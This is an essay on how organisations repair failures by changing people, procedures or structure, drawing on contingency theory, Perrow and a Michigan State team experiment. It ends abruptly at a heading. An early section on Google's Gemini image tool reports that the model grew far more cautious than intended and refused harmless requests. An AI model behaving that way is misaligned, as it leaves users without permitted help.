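# How organisations respond to failure: changing structure, changing procedures or changing people

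## Three kinds of repair after a failure, and the idea of fit

After a serious failure, an organisation can change its people, its procedures or its structure, meaning who has the authority to decide and who checks whom. Hospitals, space agencies, navies, aircraft makers and AI developers have all faced this choice. Organisation theorists treat it as part of the wider question of why a way of organising work succeeds in one setting and fails in another. Their best-known answer, contingency theory, is that no structure is best everywhere. An organisation performs well when its structure suits its task and surroundings, which the theorists call fit, and badly when it does not, which they call misfit. If they are right, the repair ought to depend on the cause of the failure. Retraining helps people who lacked a skill, but it does little when capable people failed because of how their work was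 organised.

In practice, organisations tend to combine several kinds of repair. In February 2024 Google paused the part of its Gemini chatbot that made pictures of people. Users had asked for Vikings, Nazis and popes and received images of women and people of colour, and in some cases the tool declined to depict white people. In a memo to staff, published in full in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (Albergotti, 2024), chief executive Sundar Pichai promised "structural changes, updated product guidelines, improved launch processes, robust evals and red-teaming", along with "technical recommendations". (Evals are tests of how a model behaves; red-teaming means deliberately trying to make it misbehave.)

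### Personnel, process and structure

In *Team Adaptation to Structural Misalignment* (2006), Johnson, Hollenbeck and colleagues proposed a way of sorting such lists. They devised it for an experiment with student teams, but thought it might apply equally well to departments and whole organisations.

A personnel fix is a repair aimed at people. A company might retrain the operator who made the mistake, replace the manager in charge, add staff, or move staff to jobs that suit them better.

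A process fix alters how people do the work, such as by adding a checklist before a launch or a software filter that blocks a class of harmful output. Johnson and colleagues list changes of technology among the process changes. This makes sense because a filter changes what happens to the work without changing anyone's authority. Hospital investigators also rank repairs by how little they depend on people's memory and compliance, and a technical safeguard can rank high without being a structural change.

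A structural change alters who decides, who reports to whom, how the organisation divides the work or what it rewards. For example, a safety engineer who used to report to the project manager might now report to somebody outside the project. A firm that paid bonuses for individual output might instead pay them for the whole team's results.

By these definitions, nearly everything on Pichai's list is a process fix: the guidelines, launch procedures, testing and technical recommendations. He promised structural changes but did not describe them, and he promised no personnel fix.

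Some repairs are hard to classify, and the label that a company gives them is a poor guide. A new safety team that can stop a release is a structural change, because it takes a power away from the product manager. If the product manager may ignore the team's reports, no authority has moved and the company has only hired more staff. Similarly, a launch form that the product team fills in for itself is process, but a form that needs the signature of an outsider who is free to refuse also changes the structure. Rewards are hard to classify too, since Johnson and colleagues put them under two headings. Promising a bonus to one struggling employee is an attempt to change that person, while basing everyone's pay on the team's results changes the terms on which they work together.

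In *Building for our AI future*, a later note to employees, Pichai moved the Responsible AI teams from Google's research division into Google DeepMind, the unit that builds the models, and reported that other responsibility teams had gone to a central Trust and Safety group. Google was also standardising its launch requirements and spending more on red-teaming. The moves were structural because they changed reporting lines. But Pichai mentioned no power to hold back a launch, and without one it is hard to say that oversight, the power and duty to check others' work, grew stronger. Checkers who work beside the builders learn of problems sooner, but oversight may have lost some independence because the two groups now share a chain of command.

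Google described the changes in that note as a way to improve "velocity and execution". In October 2024 the Gemini app team moved under Google DeepMind, and Pichai gave faster deployment as one of the reasons (AI News, 2024). The head of the app stepped down in April 2025, and *Google Gemini is shaking up its AI leadership ranks* (Albergotti, 2025) quoted an internal memo that explained the change as a matter of product focus. Companies reorganise and replace managers all the time, so a change that follows a failure may not be a response to it.

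Whether the process fixes were enough depends on what went wrong. Google's own account, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), traced the images to two errors. Engineers had tuned the tool to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range made no sense, and over time the model had become far more cautious than they intended, refusing harmless requests. If that account is complete, better tuning and wider testing are the right repair. However, SiliconANGLE (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the feature had gone through multiple internal reviews before launch, and that Google had still not tested all the ways it might behave unexpectedly. Perhaps the reviewers lacked the right tests, or perhaps they lacked the time or standing to insist on them. Adding tests would solve only the first problem. Nothing Google published shows which explanation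 is right, and arguing the question properly requires an account of how a structure can itself cause a failure.

### Contingency theory

Early management writers looked for principles of good organisation that would apply to any enterprise. Contingency theory emerged in the late 1950s and 1960s as a reaction against this approach. Its name means that the right structure depends on something else.

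In 1961 Tom Burns and G. M. Stalker gave the theory its best-known pair of terms, mechanistic and organic. A mechanistic organisation has narrow jobs, written rules and decisions that come down from the top. In an organic one, jobs are loosely defined, people consult sideways as much as upwards, and whoever knows most about a problem tends to settle it. *Contingency Theory*, by Talking About Organizations, summarises their conclusion that mechanistic structures suit stable surroundings and organic structures suit changing ones. A rule records a solution to a problem that somebody has already met, so while the same problems keep returning, staff can act quickly without thinking them through again. When new problems arrive, no rule covers them, and staff pass each one up to a superior who is far from the work and soon has a backlog that delays decisions.

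Lawrence and Lorsch (1967), in *Organization and environment*, studied firms in the chemical, food and packaging industries and added two more ideas, differentiation and integration. Differentiation is the extent to which departments differ in their goals, habits and sense of time. For example, a research laboratory may plan in years and a sales office in weeks. Integration is how well the departments work together, which becomes harder as differentiation grows because departments that differ more find it harder to agree. According to a blog digest, *Lessons from Paul R. Lawrence and Jay W. Lorsch*, the high-performing plastics firms, which faced an uncertain market, had a high degree of both, while successful container firms in a steadier trade had less differentiation. A firm that sets up a specialist safety department after a failure adds differentiation, and it will gain little from the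 new department unless it also integrates it with the others.

The same digest quotes a finding that makes the test harder to apply to borderline cases. In the more successful firms, the people responsible for bringing departments together got their influence more from competence and knowledge than from formal position. So a safety team with no power to stop a release may still have influence if the engineers respect it, but only for as long as they choose to listen.

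Neither pair of authors said much about how an organisation gets from the wrong structure to the right one. Lex Donaldson described this process in the 1990s and called it structural adaptation to regain fit. *Contingency theory*, from Managing Research Library, summarises the cycle. An organisation starts with a structure that suits its circumstances. Those circumstances change when it grows, adopts a new technology or branches into new products. The old structure no longer fits, performance suffers, and managers restructure until it fits again. The cycle can then begin again.

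The step from poor performance to restructuring is the least reliable. Managers have to notice that performance has fallen, trace the fall to structure and choose a better structure, and they can go wrong at each point. A profitable firm may keep a structure that doesn't fit for years because nothing forces its managers to examine it. The National Research Council's survey *Enhancing Organizational Performance* (1997) cites research on hospitals that adopted matrix structures, in which staff typically answer to two superiors, more because they were fashionable than because they suited the hospitals.

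Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished between single-loop and double-loop learning in organisations. In single-loop learning, an organisation corrects an error but keeps the goals and assumptions behind the failed action. In double-loop learning, it also questions those goals and assumptions and changes them if necessary. Each of the three kinds of repair can involve either kind of learning. For example, a company can reorganise all its reporting lines without questioning whether it should have aimed to release its product so soon.

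### The same structure on two different days

Johnson and colleagues distinguish functional structures, where each member specialises in one part of the task, from divisional structures, where each member is a generalist who handles many parts of it. They expect functional structures to do best when the work is predictable and divisional structures when it is not.

Suppose a help desk has four employees and receives 40 cases a day about billing, hardware, software and delivery. A specialist can close ten cases a day but handles only one kind, while a generalist can close eight of any kind. On a predictable day, ten cases of each kind come in. On an unpredictable day, a faulty product leads to 25 hardware cases, and five of each other kind come in.

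| | Ten cases of each kind | 25 hardware cases, five of each other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Four specialists | 40 closed | 25 closed |
| Four generalists | 32 closed | 32 closed |

On the bad day the hardware specialist closes ten cases and leaves fifteen unfinished, while three colleagues each close five and sit idle for half the day. Nobody has become less skilled or worked less hard since the day before. In general, if one queue gets *x* cases more than its usual ten and the others get *x* fewer in total, the specialists close 40 − *x*. They close more cases than the generalists when *x* is below eight and fewer when it is above eight.

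The manager could try to repair the bad day in three ways. Retraining the hardware specialist to work a fifth faster raises the total from 25 to 27. A better procedure that makes all four employees a fifth faster also gives 27, because the other three had already run out of work. Hiring a second hardware specialist raises the total to 35, but when the next surge comes in billing, the five employees close only 25 between them. Hiring would be the right repair if the surges always came in hardware. Because the manager cannot predict which queue will overflow, the division of labour should change instead.

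The example measures speed but not quality, and Johnson and colleagues think there is a trade-off between the two. They associate accuracy with centralised, functional teams that share rewards, and speed with decentralised, divisional teams that compete for them. A team therefore has to know whether it wants speed or accuracy before it can tell whether its structure fits.

### Objections and replies

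Critics complain that contingency theorists decide what fits after seeing who succeeded. Van de Ven and Drazin (1984) wanted to rescue the theory, but in *The Concept of Fit in Contingency Theory* they conceded much of this criticism. Many early researchers showed only that certain tasks and structures occur together. They never measured performance, so they assumed that the structures they found were the effective ones. Others calculated the fitting structure from the average of their own sample, which included both good and bad performers.

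The studies that did measure performance had mixed results. Lawrence Mohr studied 144 work units in 13 health departments. He expected autocratic supervisors to do best with routine work and democratic ones with non-routine work, but found no support for this. Johannes Pennings found almost no effect in 40 branch offices of a brokerage firm. Michael Tushman found some effects among about 40 research projects in one corporation, but one was the opposite of what was expected. Among the successful projects, those in more changeable surroundings had more centralised communication.

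Van de Ven and Drazin replied that these researchers had tested fit one pair of features at a time, when a structure works or fails as a whole. They proposed describing an ideal structure on many dimensions and measuring how far a real unit lies from it:

distance = √ Σ (ideal score − actual score)²

where the sum runs over all the dimensions. If the theory is right, performance should fall as distance grows. In their own preliminary test on 230 units, none of 11 dimensions showed a significant effect when they took them in pairs, but overall distance correlated with performance at −0.25. That is evidence in the theory's favour, though not a great deal of it, since a correlation of that size accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in performance. The method also invites the old circularity if the ideal comes from the same successful units that then confirm it. Diane Ferry had shown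 a way out in 1978, by deriving the ideal from high performers only and testing it on a separate group of units that she had held back.

Investigators who blame an organisation's structure after an accident might not have faulted it if nothing had gone wrong. The diagnosis is more convincing when somebody made it before the accident, or when the same fault appears in units that have not yet had one.

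Another criticism is that several structures may serve equally well, which theorists call equifinality. John Child studied airlines that faced similarly uncertain conditions and found that both centralised and decentralised ones could do well. Jay Galbraith offered a possible explanation. Uncertainty forces an organisation to handle more information, and it can do so by centralising decisions and buying better systems to support them, or by pushing decisions down and linking the lower levels to one another. Van de Ven and Drazin restate the theory to allow for this, so that an organisation's surroundings rule out some structures and managers may choose among the workable ones that remain. The restated theory is harder to refute because it rules out less. Child's successful companies did share consistent structures, whereas the weaker ones had tried to meet several demands at once and ended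 up with structures whose parts worked against each other. Repairs carry the same risk, because adding one strong central control to an otherwise decentralised organisation may produce such a mixture.

An organisation's surroundings also change, and may change again before it has finished restructuring to suit them. If so, it never reaches fit, and a theory about matching fixed structures to fixed conditions would describe no real organisation. Donaldson's defenders answer that his cycle is already a theory of change. He argued that managers can benefit without reaching perfect fit, because a partial move in the right direction (he called the result quasi-fit) also improves performance. This reply seems fair where organisations can adapt faster than conditions change. Where conditions change faster, the practical lesson is probably to prefer structures that are easy to alter.

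### Perrow's dilemma

The settings described so far each require one thing at a time, but the sociologist Charles Perrow described systems that require two incompatible things at once. His theory of normal accidents, developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, is based on two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot readily see. In a tightly coupled system, as Perrow (1999) describes it in *Normal Accidents*, there is little slack and processes, once started, must run to completion within a certain period, so trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in.

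Complex systems need local discretion, because only the people closest to the equipment have a chance of working out what an unexpected interaction means. Tightly coupled systems need central control, because there is no time to confer and everybody must carry out a prepared response at once. These needs conflict only when a system has both properties, as a nuclear plant does. An operator who sees a strange reading may need to depart from the procedure, because its author had a different fault in mind, but a departure that makes sense at one panel may upset another part of the plant within seconds. The operator cannot learn from training which risk to take, and Perrow concluded that some accidents are inevitable in such systems.

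Other researchers think that good design can achieve a great deal. They study what they call high-reliability organisations, which are designed specifically to manage technologies whose failure would be disastrous. The National Research Council committee took the idea seriously but called it a complicated undertaking. Automation moves operators to the edge of the process, yet they still have to intervene when the automatic safeguards fail, and people are notoriously bad at watching for rare events.

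In contingency theory terms, Perrow's plant faces two conflicting contingencies. Child's airlines handled such a conflict by choosing one demand and organising consistently around it. An airline can tolerate this because neglecting the other demand only makes it somewhat less efficient, but at a nuclear plant that neglect may cause an accident.

The remaining option is to change the system so that it no longer makes both demands. Perrow (1999), in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, recommended splitting such systems into separate units and monitoring the links between them. He called these structural changes difficult and accepted that the divided system would be less efficient.

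## An experiment in which teams chose what to change

Contingency theorists hold that a team whose structure does not suit its task should change the structure. Johnson and colleagues tested whether teams actually do this in a laboratory experiment at Michigan State University. They gave 78 teams of four students a structure that was wrong for the task, let them play a half-hour computer game, and asked what they wanted to change before they played again. Most teams that received no help changed how they played but kept their structure.

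The researchers had predicted this. They argued that people notice their colleagues and what their colleagues do more than they notice structure. They expected process fixes to be the most common, because a team can agree on a new method without upsetting anybody, followed by personnel fixes and then structural changes. The study first appeared as a conference paper in 2006 and then as a journal article, *Functional versus dysfunctional team change* (Johnson, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2013).

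### The game

The 312 students came from a management course and took part for course credit, with bonuses for the best teams. They played a version of a US Department of Defense simulation that researchers had adapted for people with little or no military experience. The four players on each team sat in the same room but could not see each other's screens. Each ran a base in one quarter of a map, and friendly and enemy forces moved across the map as radar tracks. The team had to disable enemy tracks quickly when they entered a restricted area, let friendly tracks pass, and avoid attacking with vehicles too weak for the target. Each base's radar covered only part of the map, so players had to ask a teammate or send a vehicle to identify a distant track.

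Each team had sixteen vehicles: four surveillance planes, four tanks, four helicopters and four jets. In the first game, each player controlled one of each type. This divisional structure would have suited attacks from all sides, but all the tracks entered at the same corner and followed the same route. The player in the busiest quarter had four vehicles, and teammates based elsewhere controlled the other twelve. In a functional structure, one player would have commanded all the tanks, another all the jets, and so on.

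The researchers knew the structure was wrong because they had already compared functional and divisional structures. In *Structural contingency theory and individual differences*, Hollenbeck, Moon and colleagues (2002) ran the simulation with 80 teams. Functional teams did better against predictable attacks, and divisional teams did better against random ones. In a report to the US Office of Naval Research, *The Influence of Training and Structure Transitioning On Command and Control Team Performance*, Ilgen and Hollenbeck (2002) explain that when divisional teams faced a predictable attack, critical vehicles were too far from the action.

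The results of the 2002 experiment also suggest how well replacing people would have worked. Intelligent players normally helped a divisional team, since each player had to master four different vehicles, but this advantage disappeared when the attacks were predictable. Emotionally stable players coped better with the misfit than anxious ones, but Ilgen and Hollenbeck report that a functional structure was still much better. Replacing the players with more intelligent ones would therefore probably have achieved little, although calmer ones might have helped.

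### The two aids

After the first game, each team had up to ten minutes to agree on any changes. A trainer stayed in the room to answer questions but otherwise took no part. At the end, the trainer asked each member whether they agreed with the decision.

Before this discussion, some teams received a short talk about the three kinds of change, a reading on what the researchers called a structure meter, or both. A control group received neither, which made four groups in what is known as a 2 by 2 design. The researchers assigned teams to the groups at random, so any difference between groups that is too large to be luck should come from the talk, the meter reading or both.

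In the talk, the trainer told teams that they did not have to change anything, but could make any combination of three changes. They could swap seats so that someone with suitable skills took over a busy base (a personnel change). They could change their strategy, for example by agreeing that everyone would keep their vehicles in their own quarter (a process change). Or they could redistribute the vehicles among the bases (a structural change). Control teams heard only that the next game would be similar and that now was the time to discuss ideas.

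Swapping seats is a mild personnel change. Teams could not dismiss a member, bring in a new one or arrange more training, so the experiment provides little evidence about those options.

To build the structure meter, the researchers went back to the data from 2002 and picked out three measures that best separated teams that fitted their task from teams that did not. These were how much players attacked tracks in their teammates' quarters, how quickly they did so, and how many points the team scored. A regression, which is a method for finding how strongly each measure is related to an outcome, gave a weight for each one. The researchers then applied those weights to each new team:

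index = w₁ × (attacks in teammates' quarters) + w₂ × (speed of those attacks) + w₃ × (points scored)

meter reading = 50 + 10 × index

The second line only puts the index on a convenient scale, on which an index of 1.2 becomes a reading of 62. The trainer explained that teams in a suitable structure mostly scored close to 50, with 95 per cent between 40 and 60. A reading of 62 or 38 would therefore suggest a misfit.

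Johnson and colleagues compared the meter to biofeedback, in which patients learn to influence their heart rate or blood pressure by watching it on a display. The meter is less direct than a blood pressure monitor, however, because it infers structure from behaviour and results. Since one of its inputs is the score, a team in the right structure that played badly might get an alarming reading. That error could do no harm here because every team was in misfit. The opposite error could have mattered, because a team that saw a number near 50 might have concluded that its structure was fine. The researchers do not report the readings, so it is unclear whether this happened.

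### What the teams chose

Of the 19 control teams, 16 made a process fix, three made a personnel fix and one changed its structure. (A team that made two kinds of change counts twice.) Process fixes were more common than the others by a margin far too large to be due to chance. The difference between three teams and one could be due to chance, so the researchers could not confirm their prediction that personnel fixes would be more common than structural changes.

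More than half of the teams with either aid alone changed their structure. The share was highest among teams with both aids, the only group in which more teams changed structure than process.

The researchers measured these differences with logistic regression, a method for yes-or-no outcomes. In the results below, a positive number means that a group made the change more often than the control group did, and a negative number means that it did so less often. An asterisk marks a result that would turn up less than one time in twenty if the aid had no effect.

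| Aid received | Structural change | Personnel fix | Process fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk only | 3.92* | 0.75 | −0.18 |
| Meter only | 3.60* | 0.08 | −1.32 |
| Both | 6.40* | 1.89* | −1.58* |

These coefficients are on a logarithmic scale of odds. Odds are the number of teams that make a change for each team that does not, so the control group's odds of changing structure were 1 to 18. Raising *e* (about 2.72) to the power of a coefficient gives the number by which the odds are multiplied. The talk multiplied the odds of a structural change by about 50, the meter by about 37, and the two together by about 600. Together they cut the odds of a process fix to about a fifth of the control group's.

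The large multipliers are imprecise because only one control team changed its structure. If two or three had done so, the multipliers would be much smaller. Given the margin of error, the true multiplier for the talk could plausibly be anything from about 5 to about 550. The experiment is strong evidence that the aids made structural change much more common, but it doesn't establish by how much.

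Personality also affected what teams changed. The students filled in a questionnaire on openness to experience, a trait that includes curiosity and willingness to try new things. A team whose average score was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the mean) higher than another's had about 2.7 times the odds of changing structure. More open teams also made more personnel fixes, but openness did not affect process fixes.

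Many teams made several changes at once. Across all four groups, 17 per cent of teams changed only their structure, 33 per cent changed only their process, and 36 per cent combined a structural change with something else. Another 8 per cent changed nothing.

### Whether the changes helped

The researchers scored each game on how fast the team identified and attacked tracks, how often it hit friendly forces, and how often it attacked with too little power. They related each team's score in the second game to the changes it had made, allowing for how well it had done in the first. In their conference slides, they report coefficients of +0.25 for structural change, −0.17 for process fixes and −0.12 for personnel fixes.

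These numbers are in standard deviations, but they have to be converted because a team either makes a change or does not. After conversion, teams that changed their structure did about half a standard deviation better than similar teams that did not. If the scores followed a bell curve, a structural change would move an average team from the middle of the field to ahead of about 69 teams in 100. A process fix would drop it to ahead of about 36, and a personnel fix to ahead of about 39. The personnel result is not statistically significant, and a difference of that size could easily be luck in a study of 78 teams.

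Personnel fixes had a clearer negative effect on how much players helped and communicated with one another. The coefficient was −0.28 for personnel fixes and +0.20 for structural change, and both were significant. Perhaps players who had moved to an unfamiliar base had less attention to spare for their teammates.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that teams that misdiagnose their problem and adjust their process may perform worse than before. Their data do not quite show this, because the researchers rescaled the scores to average zero in both games, which hides any general improvement due to practice. Teams that made process fixes fell behind the others, but they may still have played better than in their first game.

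The researchers also do not say what the process fixes were, and some may have been bad ideas. The trainer's example was for everyone to keep their vehicles in their own quarter. Because all the attacks entered at one corner, a team that followed it would have left many of its vehicles with little to do. The control teams never heard that example, but they too had only ten minutes to invent a strategy. The result applies only to the strategies the teams used, and a well-chosen process fix might have done better.

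Ilgen and Hollenbeck present what they call backing-up behaviour as one way to work around a structural misfit. Players with time to spare help a teammate who has too much to do, which evens out the workload without changing anybody's role. In a related experiment with 62 teams, they and their colleagues studied how personality relates to asking for and giving such help. They did not test whether helping works as well as restructuring.

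### Did restructuring cause the improvement?

The researchers assigned the aids at random, but the teams chose their own changes. Teams that restructured may have understood the game better and might have improved anyway. Controlling for performance in the first game only partly removes this problem.

Comparing the four groups avoids the problem because teams were randomly assigned to them. Teams with both aids scored 0.38 points higher in the second game than control teams that had done equally well in the first. This gain is substantial, at about 0.6 of a standard deviation, but only just statistically significant. Teams with one aid showed no reliable improvement, even though more than half of them had changed their structure. The theory does not easily explain this. However, each group had only about twenty teams, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

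The researchers then tested whether the aids worked by leading teams to restructure, a pattern statisticians call mediation. If so, the advantage of having both aids should shrink once the analysis controls for whether each team changed its structure. It fell from 0.38 to 0.07, close to zero. Johnson and colleagues counted their hypothesis as partly supported because the pattern held only for teams with both aids.

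Teams with both aids made more structural changes, but they also made fewer process fixes, which went with lower scores. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from avoiding process fixes. The separate coefficients, +0.25 for structural changes and −0.17 for process fixes, suggest that both played a part, but they come from comparing teams that chose their own changes.

### A problem that only structure could solve

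The researchers deliberately started every team in structural misfit, so the experiment cannot show that structural change is generally better than the alternatives, or how often real teams fail because of their structure. The highlights of *Functional versus dysfunctional team change* describe the preference for process fixes as a "decision bias", but it is a bias only when the structure is at fault.

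Johnson and colleagues recognise this and propose repeating the experiment with teams that start in a suitable structure. They warn that the talk alone might harm such teams by prompting them to restructure for no reason. The meter should in principle protect against this, because it gives teams a reason to keep a good structure. But the researchers could build it only because they had data from earlier teams in both structures, and few workplaces have such data. The researchers also note that the meter covers only one aspect of structure, the division of labour, and that a complete aid would also cover teams' people and processes.

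A more serious difficulty is that the talk also gave teams permission to restructure, whereas control teams may have assumed that the rules fixed the allocation of vehicles. The researchers concede this, and add that only a structural change required the trainer to alter the software. They reply that one control team did restructure, and that they had told every team before the first game that it was in a divisional structure and what that meant.

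The teams that saw only the meter are better evidence against this objection. Nobody gave them a list of options that included moving vehicles, yet more than half of them did it. But the trainer who explained the meter defined structure as the way the vehicles were allocated, which was a strong hint. So the experiment cannot separate teams that never thought about structure from teams that thought about it but believed they weren't allowed to change it. A manager would need to remind the first group to consider structure, but make sure the second was given the authority to change it.

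Using students is a common weakness of laboratory studies. Johnson and colleagues answer that the military officers who do this work are often lieutenants of about the same age and education, that they also sit at screens in crews that change frequently, and that the students were visibly upset when they made mistakes. This is a fair defence of the game, but it is less convincing for the choice of repair, because the students lost almost nothing by restructuring. A player who moved from the divisional to the functional structure gave up three vehicles and received three others. In an organisation, a manager may lose staff, budget or status in the same kind of change, so the preference for process fixes is probably stronger there.

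The students' reluctance to make personnel fixes may be just as specific to the laboratory. They had known one another for little more than an hour, had no employer asking who was at fault, and could at most change seats. The researchers had expected more personnel fixes and called for further work on why there were so few.

### Some structural changes are harder than their reverse

The teams in this experiment needed to move from a divisional to a functional structure. Other experiments by the same group suggest this change is harder than the reverse. In *Asymmetric adaptability*, Moon, Hollenbeck and colleagues had 66 teams switch structure between two games. Teams that went from functional to divisional did better afterwards than teams that went the other way.

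They favour habit as the explanation. Specialists have to talk to each other constantly because none of them can handle an attack alone. They keep talking if they become generalists, which does no harm and may help them share what they know. Generalists get used to working alone and saying little, so they stay quiet when they become specialists, even though the team now cannot function without communication. Ilgen and Hollenbeck add that a generalist who becomes a specialist gets a narrower job and may lose motivation.

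The group found the same lopsided pattern with authority and rewards. Hollenbeck, Ellis and colleagues (2011), in *Asymmetry in structural adaptation*, studied 93 teams and found that centralising decisions was harder than decentralising them. Decentralised teams that were put under a leader became less adaptable, as expected, but did not gain the efficiency that centralisation is supposed to bring. Johnson, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Cutthroat cooperation*, studied teams that moved from competing for individual rewards to sharing them. These teams kept withholding information and putting speed ahead of accuracy, so they behaved more like competitors than like teams that had shared rewards from the start.

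In *Dynamic Systems Theory and Dual Change Score Models*, Matusik, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019) conclude from these results that changes tend to provoke negative reactions when they reduce a team's autonomy or require people who have worked independently to depend on each other. The researchers then studied teams that had worked alone and had to join a larger network of teams, and found adverse effects on many measures, including cohesion and willingness to help.

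Some of this work has a weakness, because teams that switch in opposite directions also end up in different structures. Jundt, Ilgen and colleagues (2004), in *The Impact of Hybrid Team Structures on Performance and Adaptation*, compared 64 teams on a task with both random attacks and predictable waves. Teams that switched from a mechanistic structure (specialised and centralised) to an organic one (generalist and decentralised) did better in the second game than teams that switched the other way. But mechanistic teams had done poorly in the first game, before any team had switched. The teams that switched to that structure may therefore have struggled because it suited the task badly, whatever their habits. The study of rewards avoids this problem because it compared teams that switched to shared rewards with teams that had the same rewards throughout.

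Jundt and colleagues also tested hybrid structures, which pair generalists with a leader or specialists with no leader. These teams did better than mechanistic teams at the start, and coped better with a later change of structure than teams that switched from organic to mechanistic. An organisation that expects to restructure again may therefore be better off with a hybrid.

If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, it matters for repairs after an accident, because many of them go in the harder direction. An organisation that creates a central safety office, or requires one department to get another's approval, is taking autonomy away from people who are used to it. It may see delays before any benefit and wrongly decide that the new structure has failed. Hollenbeck and colleagues warn against assuming that a team which adopts a structure will perform like teams that have always had it.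 In the choice experiment, however, teams that restructured did better within half an hour, even though they were moving in the harder direction. They had chosen the change themselves, which may have made it easier.

No direct replication of the choice experiment seems to have appeared, and the 2013 article describes the same number of teams and the same design. The closest thing to a wider test is *Team Adaptation in Context* (Christian, Christian and colleagues, 2017), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. It found that teams adapt better when their members work together well and share an understanding of the task. How much this matters depends on what the team has to adapt to, and the paper separates changes that begin inside the team from those that come from outside, and temporary changes from lasting ones. A later review, *A Stimulus-Based Model of the Team Adaptation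 Process* (2024), criticises most research on team adaptation for lumping such cases together. In its model, a team first detects what has changed, then judges how urgent the problem is and how long it will last, and only then chooses a response.

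## Why procedures and people are changed before structure

In the Michigan State experiment, 16 of the 19 teams that received no help made a process fix. Working organisations also tend to leave structure until last. Researchers have explained this both by how people look for causes and by who would lose from a structural change.

### Searching close to the symptom

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March argued that when something goes wrong, managers look for a solution close to the symptom and to what they already do, rather than reviewing the whole organisation. They stop when they find one that seems good enough. After a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug, a hospital will look at the nurse, the label and the dosing procedure before it asks who decided how many patients each nurse should have. Cyert and March expected managers to search more widely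 only if the nearby solutions failed, and even then to turn towards departments too weak to resist, which may not be where the cause lies.

Searching this way takes little effort and often finds the right fix. A confusing label, for example, needs to be replaced with a clearer one. But it misleads managers when failures are rare, because a useless repair will seem to have worked until the next failure.

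Some evidence that organisations search more widely under pressure comes from railways. *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018), a research review, describes a study in which train companies with more accidents than their peers learned mainly from other companies' accidents, not their own. This wider search did not necessarily include their own structure. The review also reports that accidents reduce later accidents most while they are recent, perhaps because managers soon turn back to other goals. A company can write a new procedure before that happens, but it may still be arguing about a new reporting line afterwards.

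### Threat and inertia

A serious failure also frightens people. Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued in 1981 that people under threat take in less information and fall back on what they know, a pattern they called threat rigidity. Organisations under threat add rules and pass decisions to the top. Mellahi and Wilkinson, in *Managing and Coping with Organizational Failure*, describe managers in a crisis who cling to old methods and rely on rules of thumb when they should be analysing the causes.

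Moving decisions to the top is itself a structural change, so the theory implies that structure does change after a failure. It also implies that organisations become more mechanistic whatever the cause, even if the failure happened because engineers had to wait for an answer from a distant superior.

Mellahi and Wilkinson also discuss omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful failure to act. After an accident, a manager will have to defend having moved a department but may never have to explain having left it alone.

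The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman thought that organisations have good reason to leave their structures alone. Their theory of structural inertia, which Mellert, Scherbaum and colleagues (2015) explain in *Examining the relationship between organizational change and financial loss*, holds that organisations that fit their surroundings survive and the others disappear. The survivors find it hard to change core features such as their mission, lines of authority and main technology, and endanger themselves if they try. A 1986 study by Singh, House and Tucker supported the idea that such attempts are dangerous, finding that core changes were more likely than other changes to end in the organisation's death.

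Donaldson thought that managers restore fit by restructuring. Hannan and Freeman thought that fit comes about mostly because badly fitting organisations die and others replace them. Their theory is less useful for a navy or a space agency, because a government will rarely let one die, so it can keep an unsuitable structure for a long time.

### Who takes the blame

Senior managers chose the existing structure, or at least kept it. If they admit that it caused a failure, they accept part of the blame, whereas retraining or dismissing a subordinate shifts the blame to that person. Warren Boeker called this scapegoating at the top. In a 1992 study of semiconductor producers, he found that when performance was poor, powerful chief executives tended to keep their jobs while managers below them lost theirs. Boeker studied poor business results, not accidents, but a chief executive has the same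 motive after an accident and often a more obvious culprit.

Operators are often wrongly blamed for industrial accidents, according to Perrow's figures, cited by Dahlin and colleagues. Official accounts attributed 70 to 80 per cent of accidents to operator error, but the share fell to between 30 and 40 per cent when investigators re-examined the causes.

Managers who blame individuals may be sincere. People tend to attribute their own failures to circumstances and other people's to a lack of ability or effort. In a laboratory study that Dahlin and colleagues describe, people whose team had done badly blamed particular teammates rather than the team as a whole, although those who knew more about teamwork did this less. Salancik and Meindl (1984) found that when chief executives attributed poor results to causes inside the firm, the firm performed better afterwards, even if the real cause was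 clearly outside it, but those executives may also have been better managers in other ways.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker thinks pressure for quick findings leads to superficial repairs. In *Abandoning the Fallacy of a Quick Fix*, he lists four fixes he considers false: reprimanding the people involved, retraining them, writing a procedure and adding a little more technology. All four are personnel or process fixes. His criticism is fair only when a manager chooses a fix before knowing the cause.

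### What investigators look for

Investigators also have habits that can keep an independent investigation from correcting these tendencies. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, examined eight accident investigation manuals. The manuals generally covered organisation as well as people, technology and information, but all eight relied on what the researchers call complex linear models, which trace an accident back through a chain or tree of contributing causes. Each cause that investigators identified then typically became a separate problem to fix. An operator skipping a step is easier to list as such a problem than two departments each thinking the other was checking, because neither department did anything unusual.

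Investigators must also decide when to stop asking why. If an operator misread a gauge, investigators can ask why it was hard to read, who approved it and why nobody objected. Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, note that the stopping point is arbitrary and depends on assumptions about how accidents happen. These assumptions are often simple. *Mental causal models of incidents communicated in licensee event reports*, a study of incident reports from Swedish nuclear power plants, found that the most common kind of explanation named a single cause.

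Practical limits also matter. For *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 22 accident investigators from different fields in Sweden. Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", those for which somebody could already see a practical remedy. This rule favours process fixes, because an investigator can recommend a checklist without asking anyone to give up authority. The researchers attributed most such departures from the ideal to the conditions investigators worked under, not to faulty reasoning. Better training would therefore solve only part of the problem.

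### Deaths after heart surgery

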